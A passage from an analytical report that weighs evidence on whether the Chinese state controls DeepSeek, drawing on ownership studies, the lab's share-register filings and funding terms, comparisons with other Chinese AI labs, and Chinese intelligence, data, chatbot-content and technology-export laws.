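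If the state fully controlled its own companies and left private ones alone, every state-owned company and no private company would have adopted the clauses. Lin and Milhaupt searched the 2015 to 2018 filings of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, then read the amended charters by hand.

| | State-owned | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted any party clauses | about 90% | about 6% |
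| Of those, board must consult the party committee first | 74% | 37% |
| Of those, Party can nominate directors and managers | 66% | 23% |
| Of those, chairman is also party secretary | 34% | 5% |

Lin and Milhaupt read these results as evidence that the line between state and private companies is blurred. One state company in ten ignored a mandatory policy for more than three years, while 143 private companies followed it even though it did not apply to them. These private companies were more likely to have a director or chief executive who had held a government or party post. Most chose only symbolic clauses, which suggests that they wanted to show loyalty without giving the Party a formal say.

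The same figures also show how much ownership matters. According to the first two rows combined, the board had to consult the party committee first at about two thirds of all listed state-owned companies and about 2% of private ones. This doesn't rule out informal control, since an official can telephone a private company whatever its charter says. But anyone who claims that private and state-owned companies are nearly the same has to explain this large observable difference.

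The study also gives some support to the exposure prediction. State-owned companies with large outside shareholders adopted the clauses less often, as did those separated from the state by more layers of ownership. This is a correlation among state-owned companies, and it concerns the wording of charters. Companies that attracted large outside shareholders may also have been more commercially minded to begin with. The pattern is still what one would expect if strong outside shareholders protect a company from political demands. *Foreign Political Interference in the Governance of Listed Companies* (Chen and Lin, 2021) makes a related argument about Chinese businesses listed in Hong Kong, that how a company's stakeholders interact shapes the market's response to the Party's campaign.

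### Whether private firms want the state's money

If state investors never interfered, a profit-seeking company should be as happy to take their money as anyone else's. Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023), in *Investing with the Government*, tested this with an experiment on Chinese venture capital and private equity. They worked with Zero2IPO, which collects data on the industry and introduces fund managers to investors. In 2019, 688 fund managers, 43% of those invited, each rated 20 invented investor profiles from 1 to 10. The profiles varied at random in features such as size, location and government ties. Zero2IPO promised to use the ratings to match the managers with real investors, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. They were told to assume that each investor was already interested in them.

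Government ties lowered an investor's rating by 0.114 points on average, which Colonnelli and colleagues calculate is equivalent to giving up nearly $70 million of potential investment. But ratings typically varied by about two points, so government ties explained very little of the variation.

The average also hides large differences:

- Ties to the central government lowered the rating by 0.327 points, about three times the average effect. Provincial ties lowered it by 0.112. Local ties had no clear effect, perhaps because local officials can speed up permits and grant tax breaks.
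- The dislike came from private fund managers, who marked government-linked investors down by 0.173 points. Managers with some state ownership were indifferent. This contrast became weaker, and no longer statistically significant, once the researchers allowed for some managers giving higher ratings in general.
- The private managers with the best investment records disliked government investors most.

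In follow-up surveys, managers mainly complained of political interference in investment decisions. This is relevant to DeepSeek because many of its recent investors came in through a partnership. Limited partners are supposed to be passive, but Colonnelli and colleagues note that government partners often add restrictions after investing, for example by favouring particular firms, places or industries. A state investor may therefore make demands even without a vote. Whether it can enforce them depends on how much the founder needs its money or goodwill.

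In a parallel experiment, by contrast, 312 investors rated invented fund managers about 0.65 points higher when the managers already had government investors. No other feature raised the rating as much. State money may thus reduce a company's independence somewhat while making it easier to raise money from other investors.

Chinese companies have accepted a great deal of state investment. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *The Rise of State-Connected Private Owners in China*, used the registration records of all Chinese firms to trace who had invested alongside whom. They found a hierarchy in which the largest private owners had direct equity ties with state owners, the next largest had ties with those private owners, and the smallest had no ties to the state. According to *The Rise of the State-Connected Private Sector in China*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, more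 than 100,000 private owners had direct ties in 2019 and held 15% of the country's registered capital. Another 3.5 million had indirect ties and held a further 18%. The number with direct ties had almost tripled since 2000.

These ties seem to have helped private businesses. In *Special Deals from Special Investors* (2021), Bai, Hsieh and colleagues estimate that the spread of such ties may have raised the private sector's output by 4.2% a year between 2000 and 2019. The estimate depends on their model, in which a favour from a state investor passes down the hierarchy to smaller companies, being roughly right. Some companies may also have attracted state partners because they were already successful.

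The two sets of findings are compatible because Bai and colleagues recorded the deals that companies made, while Colonnelli and colleagues measured what fund managers would prefer if everything else were equal. In practice, about half of the investors active in Chinese venture capital and private equity from 2015 to 2019 had some state ownership, and on average these supplied about six times as much capital as the others. A founder who dislikes state money may therefore still decide that he needs it. None of this research measured how often state partners overruled private owners.

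### Government contracts and innovation

The state can also influence a company as a customer. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studied Chinese facial recognition companies that won contracts from police and other public security agencies. Some agencies had many surveillance cameras and could give a contractor a lot of video to train its software on, while others had little to give. The researchers compared what companies produced after data-rich and data-poor contracts, which helps separate the effect of the data from that of the money and prestige that come with any police contract.

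Companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software. According to an earlier version of the study (2021), this is because a company can use the same data for both government and commercial products. That version also lists possible drawbacks of state demand for surveillance, which can distort innovation, draw resources away from other work and infringe on civil liberties.

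In principal-agent terms, access to valuable data is a reward, and the threat of losing it works like a fine. A company that depends on police video has reason to please the police even if they own none of its shares. But the study measured software output and did not test whether contractors obeyed officials on other matters. A company may sell to the police simply because they pay well and have useful data.

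### Applying this to frontier labs

These studies are most useful for showing how common state ties are among private companies. If every state arm had a founder with a political post, and 95% of the largest private companies did too, the likelihood ratio would be only 100 ÷ 95, or about 1.05, so such a post would be very weak evidence that a large company is a state arm. A state minority shareholder is similarly weak evidence for a large company, but stronger evidence for a small one, because such ties are rare among small companies. DeepSeek is harder to compare because its staff is like a small company's, while the money it has raised is like a very large company's.

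In the experiment on fund managers, the best private managers were the most reluctant to take state money. One would therefore expect a capable private firm with enough cash to refuse it, as DeepSeek did in early 2025. A state arm would be somewhat less likely to refuse, although one with a rich founder might not need the money either. DeepSeek's later acceptance of state money is weak evidence of a change in control, because private companies often accept it when they need a lot of capital.

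The evidence that outside shareholders protect a company applies less well to DeepSeek, because it comes from listed companies whose shareholders could vote down a charter amendment. DeepSeek's investors could not block a change that officials wanted and Liang accepted. They might still make him less sensitive to fines on the company, as in the worked example, but officials could put pressure on him personally instead. A lab with several strong shareholders or a stock market listing would be a better case for the exposure prediction.

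The findings on facial recognition are even harder to apply to language model developers. Police video is close to ideal for training facial recognition software, whereas language models learn mainly from text, much of it from the public internet. The closest equivalent may be computing power, since a lab that needed the state's help to get chips could become dependent in a similar way, but Beraja and colleagues did not study this.

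The company data are also a limited guide to AI labs because most of them end in 2019 or earlier, before the authorities acted against Ant and before any of today's labs had released a chatbot. Frontier AI matters more to the central government than cooking oil or the average listed company, so averages from the wider economy probably understate how much pressure officials would put on a lab they disagreed with. An open release also differs from most business decisions because officials cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. They can punish the founder afterwards, but that prevents a release only if he expects to be punished.

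The cooking oil and Rizhao Steel cases suggest that we can't safely assume any private Chinese company is beyond the state's reach. They fit the hypothesis that the state can steer private firms better than the hypothesis that these firms are arms of the state, because officials had to intervene in both cases to get what they wanted. Two cases are weak evidence of how often this happens.

The two predictions are hard to test by comparing how DeepSeek acted before and after the 2026 funding rounds. DeepSeek also became far richer and more prominent over the same period, and what officials wanted from it may have changed. If it gave way to them more often afterwards, its new state investors would be only one possible reason.

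## What share registers and funding terms show

Chinese companies list their shareholders in a public register, and data firms republish the entries, so outsiders can follow DeepSeek's ownership quite closely. The entry for the group's main company in Hangzhou changed in July 2026, after the first funding round, and again on 17 November, after the second.

| Registered shareholder | January 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
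|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo partnership of Liang and his associates | 99% | 60.2% | 49.7% |
| Liang in his own name | 1% | 31.0% | 25.6% |
| First-round partnership (Hangzhou Chengli) | none | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Second-round partnership (Hangzhou Chengyan) | none | none | 17.3% |
| National AI fund | none | 0.28% | 0.39% |
| **Liang's total economic interest** | 84% | 81.6% | 67.4% |

The investors' July holdings come from a report on the financial portal 东方财富网, and all the November holdings come from a later report on the news portal 中华网. The July figures for Liang and the Ningbo partnership are derived from the November entry, because only the second-round partnership and the national AI fund added capital after July.

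The bottom row shows Liang's economic interest, which is his share of the company's value, with or without votes. It adds his part of the Ningbo partnership's stake to the shares in his own name. The three figures come from Barboza, the data vendor WireScreen and 凤凰网, and they are consistent if Liang held about 84% of the partnership throughout. For July, his direct 31.0% plus 84% of the partnership's 60.2% gives WireScreen's figure of 81.6%.

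The first round diluted Liang's associates much more than it diluted him. Outside investors took 8.8% of the company. His associates' interest fell from about 16% to just under 10%, but his total interest fell by only two or three percentage points because the holding in his own name had grown from 1% to 31%. He put 20 billion yuan into the round, which would have bought less than 6% of the company at the price outsiders paid. He must have acquired the rest of the increase on other terms, which are not in the published entries.

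### The terms of the June round

Most of the investors had to put their money into a limited partnership managed by Liang instead of becoming DeepSeek shareholders themselves, according to The Business Times' *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). The limited partners supply money in return for a share of the gains, while the general partner makes the decisions, including how to vote the DeepSeek shares the partnership owns. The same company is general partner of both the first-round and second-round partnerships, and Liang owns 99% of that company, the business news outlet 第一财经 reported.

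The technology news site The Information reported the other terms, and 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarises its report in Chinese. Investors gave up their votes and agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed on a stock market sooner. The only exception was the national AI fund, which bought its shares directly and so has a vote.

Tencent has no vote, although no other company outside Liang's control has invested more in DeepSeek. It put about 10 billion yuan into each round, which gave it a third of the first-round partnership and 9.6% of the second-round one. Together these stakes are worth about 4% of DeepSeek.

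The lock-up, reported only for the first round, removes another source of pressure. Investors without votes can usually still sell, and a large sale can embarrass a founder and make it harder for him to raise money again. First-round investors cannot sell until 2031 or a listing, whichever comes first. The lock-up may end well before 2031, since 第一财经 relays reports that DeepSeek plans to submit a prospectus around the end of 2026 and list in 2027.

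In the second round, investors who came in through the partnership, including the state-owned ones, again have no voting rights, writes 郭文青, a reporter for the news outlet 潮新闻. An insider told the newspaper 科创板日报 that some investors asked for better terms but found almost no room to negotiate. Investors also received little information about the company. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure.

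This last detail is useful evidence of DeepSeek's independence, because an arm of the state would probably have accommodated a state investor. But the evidence is thin, since it rests on one anonymous source and the investor may have been a minor local fund whose wishes no senior official cared about.

### What DeepSeek was worth

Press reports disagree about DeepSeek's valuation, which people often use to estimate an investor's share by dividing the investor's payment by it. For June, 第一财经 gives about 330 billion yuan and Jiang gives about 400 billion, both including the new money. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) gives more than US$50 billion, or roughly 340 billion yuan.

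The register offers a way to check. 郭 puts the national AI fund's payment in June at about 0.98 billion yuan, which other reports round to 1 billion. The fund received 0.28% of the company:

0.98 billion ÷ 0.279% ≈ 351 billion yuan

This fits a valuation of 300 billion yuan before the round plus the 51 billion DeepSeek raised, and it also fits Li's figure. At Jiang's valuation of 400 billion, the fund would have received only about 0.25%, so that valuation is probably too high.

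The same check works for the second round. Tencent's 10 billion yuan bought 9.5653% of the second-round partnership, so the partnership must have collected about 104.5 billion in all. With the fund's second payment of about 1 billion, the total is the 105.5 billion that the press reported. The partnership received 17.265% of DeepSeek:

104.5 billion ÷ 17.265% ≈ 605.5 billion yuan

The total of 605.5 billion is 500 billion before the round plus 105.5 billion of new money, but Yicai Global and several Chinese outlets give 615.5 billion. The extra 10 billion may be an error that one outlet copied from another, or it may include something the register does not show. The gap is less than 2% and does not affect the state's share, because the register records percentages directly.

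These checks also suggest that investors bought into the Hangzhou company itself. If much of DeepSeek's value belonged to a parent company abroad, the payments and the registered percentages would be unlikely to match so well.

### The state's share

No state body appeared on the register until July 2026, when the national AI fund held 0.28%. The fund seems to have been the only state investor in the first round. It put in 0.98 billion yuan, or 1.9% of the 51 billion raised, and The Information put state money at 2%. The first-round partnership consisted of Tencent, CATL, NetEase, JD.com and several private investment firms.

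State investors supplied about 27% of the second round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed by 智东西. The round as a whole bought 17.4% of DeepSeek, of which 17.3% went to the partnership and almost 0.2% to the fund. The state's total economic interest is then:

- 27% of 17.4%, or 4.7%, from the second round
- 0.2% left from the fund's first purchase, after the second round diluted it
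- about 4.9% in all

Many outlets repeated the 27% figure, but all of them relied on The Information. The November filings are separate evidence, because they name every partner in the second-round partnership. The partners' shares in the next table come from 科创板日报, and the table includes the companies that 智东西 describes as state-owned.

| State investor | Share of second-round partnership | Economic interest in DeepSeek |
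|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| CITIC Securities, a brokerage | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| China Life, an insurer (related fund) | 4.78% | 0.83% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 0.50% |
| CICC, an investment bank (two vehicles) | 1.91% | 0.33% |
| SMIC, a chip manufacturer (related fund) | 1.60% | 0.28% |
| National AI fund | holds its shares directly | 0.39% |
| **Total** | 26.5% | about 5.0% |

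The fund's second payment and these partners' payments total about 28.6 billion yuan, or 27% of the round. The Information's figure was therefore right if SMIC counts as a state company. Without SMIC, the share would be slightly under 26%.

The 4.9% estimate depends on two simplifications with opposite effects. It treats every state-controlled company as wholly state-owned, although China Mobile, CITIC Securities and SMIC are listed and also have private shareholders. Tracing each holding back to its final owners would give the state a smaller share. The estimate also treats private investment funds as entirely private, but their backers can include other organisations. The fund that Monolith, a Beijing venture firm, used for the second round had 13 listed companies among its backers, including the video site Bilibili and the drinks chain Mixue. State bodies could similarly have backed some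 of the other funds, and counting their stakes would raise the estimate.

### Who has the votes

The state's share of the votes is much smaller than its share of the value. Shareholders in a Chinese limited company vote in proportion to their registered capital unless the company's charter provides otherwise. On that basis, the national AI fund has 0.39% of the votes and the other state investors have none.

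Liang directs at least 49.9% of the shares, counting those in his own name and those held by the two investor partnerships. If he also controls the Ningbo partnership, he directs 99.6%. He very probably does, since he owns about 84% of it, but legal control belongs to the general partner, not the largest investor. The fund's vote is too small to pass or block anything, since blocking a change to the charter takes more than a third of the votes.

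A direct shareholder has some rights that Tencent lacks. Chinese company law lets even the smallest shareholder of a limited company inspect board resolutions, financial reports and the minutes of shareholder meetings. The fund can therefore demand some information from DeepSeek, which is one part of Bovens's definition of accountability, but its shares alone give it no way to impose consequences.

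The fund might have stronger rights by contract, such as a board seat or a veto over a change of business. These would be in the charter or a shareholders' agreement. None of the accounts by WireScreen, 智东西 and 郭 describes any special rights or quotes either document. This is the most important gap in the evidence about DeepSeek's ownership, because a 0.39% stake with a veto over model releases would give the state more control than a 30% stake without votes.

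Nobody has explained publicly why the fund alone received a vote. Its rules may require it to hold shares directly, as the rules of the state investor that stayed out of the second round apparently did. It may also have wanted influence over the company. Either way, DeepSeek gave a national fund an exception that it later refused another state investor. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek gives way to central government when it has to, since a fully independent company might also have made the exception to win the fund's goodwill.

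### Four other Chinese labs

DeepSeek is one of five independent Chinese developers that WireScreen compared in August 2026. The table uses WireScreen's figures for the other four and the November filings for DeepSeek.

| Lab | Founders' position | State holding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Hangzhou | Liang has 67.4% of the value and at least 49.9% of the votes | About 4.9%, mostly without votes |
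| Moonshot AI, Beijing | Yang Zhilin has 51.8% of the Chinese company | 18.1%, traced to eighteen government bodies |
| Zhipu, Beijing | Eight shareholders acting together have 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| StepFun, Shanghai | No current figure | Shanghai state investors and others, size unknown |
| MiniMax, Shanghai | Yan Junjie had 72.1% of the votes when the company listed | None recorded |

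The Zhipu figures should be the most reliable, because WireScreen took them from the prospectus for Zhipu's Hong Kong listing in January 2026. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a day later, so its shareholdings are also public. StepFun changed its legal form in April 2026, and its new register was not yet available in August. WireScreen knew that Shanghai state vehicles, China Life and Pudong Venture Capital had joined StepFun's January funding round, but not how much they held.

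Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, including the founder, Tencent and several investment funds. None of the thirteen is a government body. WireScreen traced each fund back to its own investors and found eighteen government bodies among the ultimate investors. The largest holder was the national pension fund with 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau with 2.7% and SASAC with 1.3%. The smallest was a district office with 0.1%. WireScreen recorded another 4.5% for state enterprises and 3.6% for government guidance funds, but did not include either in the total.

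There are good reasons to doubt that state shareholdings measure state control. If they did, Moonshot would be under far more state control than DeepSeek. But more than a third of the 18.1% state shareholding in Moonshot belongs to a pension fund, whose main interest is presumably the return. The rest belongs to seventeen bodies at different levels of government, including the city of Yangzhou, and nothing suggests that they act together. They also invested through funds, whose managers deal with Moonshot.

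State money is also so common among these labs that we can't infer much about any one of them from it. Four of the five have some, as do many large private Chinese companies. DeepSeek was unusual in 2025 because it had none, but by late 2026 it was more like the others.

The percentages are only roughly comparable. State-controlled companies hold nearly all of DeepSeek's 4.9%, and WireScreen might classify them differently from the bodies behind Moonshot. The Moonshot total doesn't appear in any filing. WireScreen calculated it, and an error in one fund's list of partners would change the result.

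### Subsidies, golden shares and party organisations

The best-known claim that the state subsidised DeepSeek comes from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. RFA's *China’s DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) reported that Zhejiang's authorities had listed High-Flyer as a National High-tech Enterprise in December 2023. Companies with this status pay less tax and can receive research subsidies. RFA took this to suggest that DeepSeek had government support at the highest level.

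The listing is weak evidence for that conclusion. The listed entity is High-Flyer's management partnership in Ningbo, not DeepSeek, and RFA did not say how much any subsidy was worth. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies have the same status, so it is far more common than the technology-centre status that counted against DJI. A profitable firm that employs many programmers would apply for it simply to lower its tax bill. State arms and independent firms must therefore be almost equally likely to have it.

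The 1 million yuan that DeepSeek started with was its registered capital, a nominal amount used to divide up the shares. According to 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026), registered capital was only about 16.4 million yuan in August 2026, two months after DeepSeek had raised 51 billion. RFA also suggested that government ties could explain how DeepSeek grew so fast from 1 million yuan. But High-Flyer had spent 1 billion yuan on one computing cluster before DeepSeek existed, so the lab's early progress can be explained without hidden funding.

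A golden share is a small state holding, often about 1%, that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto. In 2021, for example, a state-owned company took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent, and received a board seat. DeepSeek's main company cannot have had a golden share in early 2025, because its only shareholders were Liang and the Ningbo partnership. The national AI fund's stake is the only one that could be a golden share now. It is the right size, but there is no public evidence that it carries special rights. The state could also hold a golden share in a subsidiary, as in the ByteDance case.

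A party organisation is a Communist Party branch or committee inside a company. The reports on DeepSeek's funding by 科创板日报, 郭 and Yicai Global do not mention one at DeepSeek or High-Flyer, and neither does WireScreen's study. This is almost no evidence that the companies lack one, because these sources covered investors and prices, and a share register does not list party branches.

Finding a party branch would not be much more informative, because the Party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three members work, and a Chinese company with 400 employees would very likely have three. The branch's activities would reveal more. Lin and Milhaupt's charter data suggest what to look for, such as a rule that the board must consult the party committee, or a chairman who is also party secretary. Nobody has published DeepSeek's charter, so outsiders cannot check. A Shanghai listing would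 help, because a prospectus has to disclose government grants and describe how the company is governed.

### What the filings leave out

Chinese filings cover only Chinese companies. Many Chinese start-ups have a parent company in the Cayman Islands, in which foreign venture funds and often the founders hold their shares, and that parent files nothing in China. WireScreen cites reports, which Moonshot has never confirmed, that Alibaba owns between about 15% and 36% of Moonshot. Yang's 51.8% and the government bodies' 18.1% leave only about 30% on the Chinese register, so if the higher reports are right, at least part of Alibaba's stake must be in a company abroad. The state's share of the whole Moonshot group could then be quite different from 18.1%.

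Tracing shares to their final owners can also produce misleading names. WireScreen attributes 1.7% of DeepSeek to Pony Ma and 1.0% to Xu Chenye, two founders of Tencent, and concludes that their exposure is personal as well as corporate. Its figures for DeepSeek match the filings well, but this conclusion is probably wrong. Tencent's entire interest in DeepSeek was only about 2.8% at the time, so the two founders' figures account for almost all of it. More likely, the founders are the registered owners of a Tencent company in China, and contracts pass the benefits to Tencent's listed parent, a common arrangement among Chinese internet companies.

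The Hangzhou company is also only part of DeepSeek. 东方财富网 reports that the company paid social insurance for 46 people in 2025, and DeepSeek had about 400 employees in 2026. Rapid hiring may explain some of the difference, but other companies in the group probably employ many of the staff. Each has its own register entry, and the reports on the two funding rounds do not discuss these companies.

An investor can also influence a company by supplying something it needs. SMIC's economic interest in DeepSeek is about 0.28% and carries no vote, but SMIC is also China's largest contract chipmaker, and advanced chips are scarce there. 智东西 reports that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 19 million yuan in China in October 2026, more than five times the price in most countries. A lab that depended on Chinese-made chips would have to take a state-owned supplier's wishes seriously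 even if the supplier owned none of its shares. Nobody has reported that SMIC has used its position to influence DeepSeek, and a share register would not show such pressure.

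## What Chinese law allows the state to require

Chinese statutes give officials powers over every company in the country, so they can make demands on an AI lab without owning shares in it or controlling its supply of chips. They can demand information and technical help, limit what a chatbot tells the Chinese public, and supervise the transfer of technology abroad. Companies must also accommodate Party branches. A 2025 law promises private companies some protection in return.

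### Information and technical help

The best-known of these statutes is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Three of its articles matter most for a company:

- Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret whatever they learn about it.
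- Article 8 requires intelligence work itself to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.
- Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", in the translation by Du and Yu (2020), who run a guide to Chinese law.

Only the state security agencies, the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence can use Article 14. Military intelligence answers only to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. An official at the planning agency who wanted DeepSeek's data would need another legal basis.

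Several other laws impose similar duties:

- The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The officers must first go through "strict approval procedures". The same law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without Chinese approval.
- The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to give the same agencies technical support. An amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. It kept this duty, raised the maximum fine for the worst security failures to 10 million yuan, and added an article that promises both state support for AI research and closer monitoring of AI's risks.
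- The Counterespionage Law requires companies to answer truthfully when state security officers investigate espionage. China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), an English text of the revised law, includes the theft or illegal supply of data related to national security in the definition of espionage.
- The DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2015) translation contains a more general duty on organisations to help the security agencies and the military.

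These duties apply to whatever data a lab has. DeepSeek has the conversations people hold through its own app, but it receives nothing from someone who downloads its weights and runs them on their own computer. It could not easily avoid these duties by deleting all its data, because the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

The formal penalties are small for a rich company. A company that refuses a data request under the Data Security Law can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, about a hundred-thousandth of what DeepSeek raised in June 2026. The risk is greater for individuals, because under the National Intelligence Law anyone who obstructs intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases.

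### The dispute over Article 7

Critics of Chinese technology often cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law as proof that any Chinese company must spy when the state tells it to. Others read the article as a general statement of principle and think the rest of the law limits what officials can ask for.

The broad reading relies on how little the text rules out. Article 7 covers every organisation, and the law neither defines intelligence work precisely nor lists the kinds of help that officials can demand. An early commentary, CCAS's *CHINA-NATIONAL INTELLIGENCE LAW*, calls the new obligations "open-ended". It finds that, after a May 2017 draft, the drafters had to soften some requirements and make it less explicit whom those requirements covered, but kept the broad language. A company that had helped could not admit it because of the duty of secrecy, so a company's denial is weak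 evidence.

Supporters of the narrow reading point to the structure of the law. Article 7 is a general provision and does not name anyone who can issue an order. The power to make demands comes from Article 14, which covers only "necessary" help with lawful work. Another article forbids officers to exceed their authority or infringe a company's lawful rights. The law penalizes obstructing intelligence work but sets no penalty for failing to volunteer help. Older Chinese security laws contained similar duties, so the 2017 law may have changed less than many people assume.

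Huawei relied on the narrow reading in 2018, when it gave the US telecoms regulator a legal opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. The firm argued that no Chinese law allowed officials to order a manufacturer to plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, who co-wrote the paper on Huawei's ownership, replied that the opinion missed the point, which was whether anything would stop the party-state from getting its way. He argued that legal limits that no court enforces would not stop it.

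The narrow reading is the better interpretation of Article 7 alone, but it makes less difference than its supporters suggest. If state security officers want a user's conversations from a server in Hangzhou, Article 14 and the Data Security Law let them demand the data, and the lab must hand it over on either reading. The readings differ over more unusual requests, such as an order to hide a back door in a model before its release. "Support" could cover such an order on the broad reading, while officials would need a clearer legal basis on the narrow one. Neither side has cited a Chinese court ruling on the point.

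Clarke's objection is stronger because it does not depend on the wording, but it also weakens the usual argument from Article 7. If officials could compel a company without the law, they could have done so before 2017, and Article 7 is not the reason Chinese companies are risky.

Article 7 binds every Chinese firm, so it is not evidence that DeepSeek in particular is an arm of the state. It would bind DeepSeek under all three hypotheses and therefore doesn't favor any of them. The laws on data and intelligence do make it more plausible that officials could steer any Chinese firm, but they don't show whether an agency has ever sent DeepSeek a request or, if it did, how the lab responded.

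### What a firm can do if it objects

A company that considers an intelligence request unlawful can complain about the officers under Article 27 of the National Intelligence Law. The body that receives the complaint must investigate it and report the outcome. But that body is another part of the state, and the law does not suspend the request in the meantime.

Chinese companies can sue government agencies over ordinary fines and licences, and sometimes win, but they have much less chance in security matters. The Administrative Litigation Law bars lawsuits over "acts of state" such as defence and diplomacy, and the Supreme People's Court has also barred them over steps that the police and state security agencies take in criminal investigations. The Foreign Investment Law and the Data Security Law both make national security review decisions final.

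Other governments also compel companies to hand over data in secret, as defenders of Chinese companies often point out. The main difference is who can overrule the request. In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with American surveillance orders and argued its case before a secret court. It lost in 2008, both there and on appeal, but judges outside the intelligence agencies heard its objections and could have ruled for it. A Chinese lab has nowhere comparable to take its objections, so it would probably have to negotiate by asking officers to narrow the request or show their approval documents.

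### Rules on what chatbots can tell the public

Chinese regulators can make a lab explain much more about its chatbot's answers than about most other things. Under rules from December 2021, listed in the timeline in MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies require companies to file their recommendation algorithms. The rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023.

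The Interim Measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion, damages the national image or endangers national security, as well as more widely banned material such as obscenity. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the regulator. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report it.

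A technical standard of 2024 made the assessment more concrete:

- The lab prepares at least 2,000 test questions that cover the listed risks. When people check a random sample of the model's answers, at least 90% must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. A lab therefore cannot pass by having its model refuse every question about China.

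Of these laws, the Interim Measures come closest to accountability as Bovens defines it. During an inspection, a provider must explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how its algorithms work. The regulator can then order changes or suspend the service.

The rules do not cover research, internal use or services that the Chinese public cannot use, so a German company that runs DeepSeek's weights in Frankfurt has no duties under them. If the model still avoids the same subjects there, as some tests find, the cause is probably training that DeepSeek did to comply with general law in China.

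Chinese law has so far required less of the underlying models than of the services built on them. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group described the requirements for models as "modest" in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the World AI Conference in July 2026. At the conference, Xi Jinping called for new AI laws and systems for monitoring risk. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another consultancy, expected the immediate result to be more testing before release and stricter rules on what labs can publish.

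### Party branches and the protection of private firms

Article 18 of the current Company Law, in force since July 2024, requires any company with a party organisation set up under the Party's constitution to provide "necessary conditions" for that organisation's activities. In practice this might mean a meeting room and some time off work.

Article 170 of the same law is much stronger, but it applies only to companies that the state owns or controls. In those companies, the party organisation plays a "leadership role" and discusses major business decisions. State investors hold too little of DeepSeek for Article 170 to apply. A party branch at DeepSeek would have a legal right to meet, but not to approve a model or choose a manager. The Party's constitution also lets a branch in a private company "guide and supervise" the company's compliance with the law, which could give an energetic party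 secretary some influence.

Chinese law also protects private companies and their owners from officials. The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since 20 May 2025, covers companies that Chinese citizens control, including DeepSeek. It protects their property and their freedom to run their own business, forbids officials to impose fees and fines without a legal basis, and limits police seizures of assets from companies in other provinces. Officials who break these rules can face disciplinary action.

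Private companies had complained about these abuses, so the law may well help them against a city government short of money. It would help DeepSeek much less against state security officers, because it does not exempt private companies from the intelligence or data laws, commits them to the Party's leadership, and leaves much of the enforcement to higher-level officials. An owner in Du Shuanghua's position at Rizhao Steel might have used it to resist a provincial takeover, but only if Beijing had taken his side.

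### The outbound-investment rules of July 2026

The newest rules concern technology that leaves China. In April 2026 the government blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. The State Council then issued regulations on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July. According to *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026), companies must get approval before transferring export-controlled goods, technology, services or related data abroad, or using them there.

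The rules make it harder for a founder to escape Chinese control by moving the company. According to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, they govern a company's people and shares, while a separate catalogue determines which technologies are controlled. TechNews' *中國加強監管海外投資，限制 AI 高科技人才外流* (2026) reported that the change worried businesses, partly because Beijing was also restricting technical experts from leaving the country.

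### The draft export catalogue

The catalogue lists technologies that the government bans from export or allows to be exported only with a licence. In August 2020 the ministries used it to give Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok, by adding personalised recommendation technology of the kind the app uses. They adjusted the list again in July 2025, according to a notice on the Hong Kong trade department's website.

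On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed a much larger change. The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), proposes to add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The ministries invited comments until 15 November. They had not published a final version by 28 October, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), so the thresholds below come from the draft.

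A large language model would need a licence if it met any one of these conditions:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.
- Its developer trained it on what the government calls "important data" and offers it as a service.

The draft would also restrict exports of advanced agents, AI chip design, and the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards. It would ban some exports, including AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and models trained on China's "core data". The Data Security Law defines core data as data related to national security, the most vital parts of the economy or major public interests.

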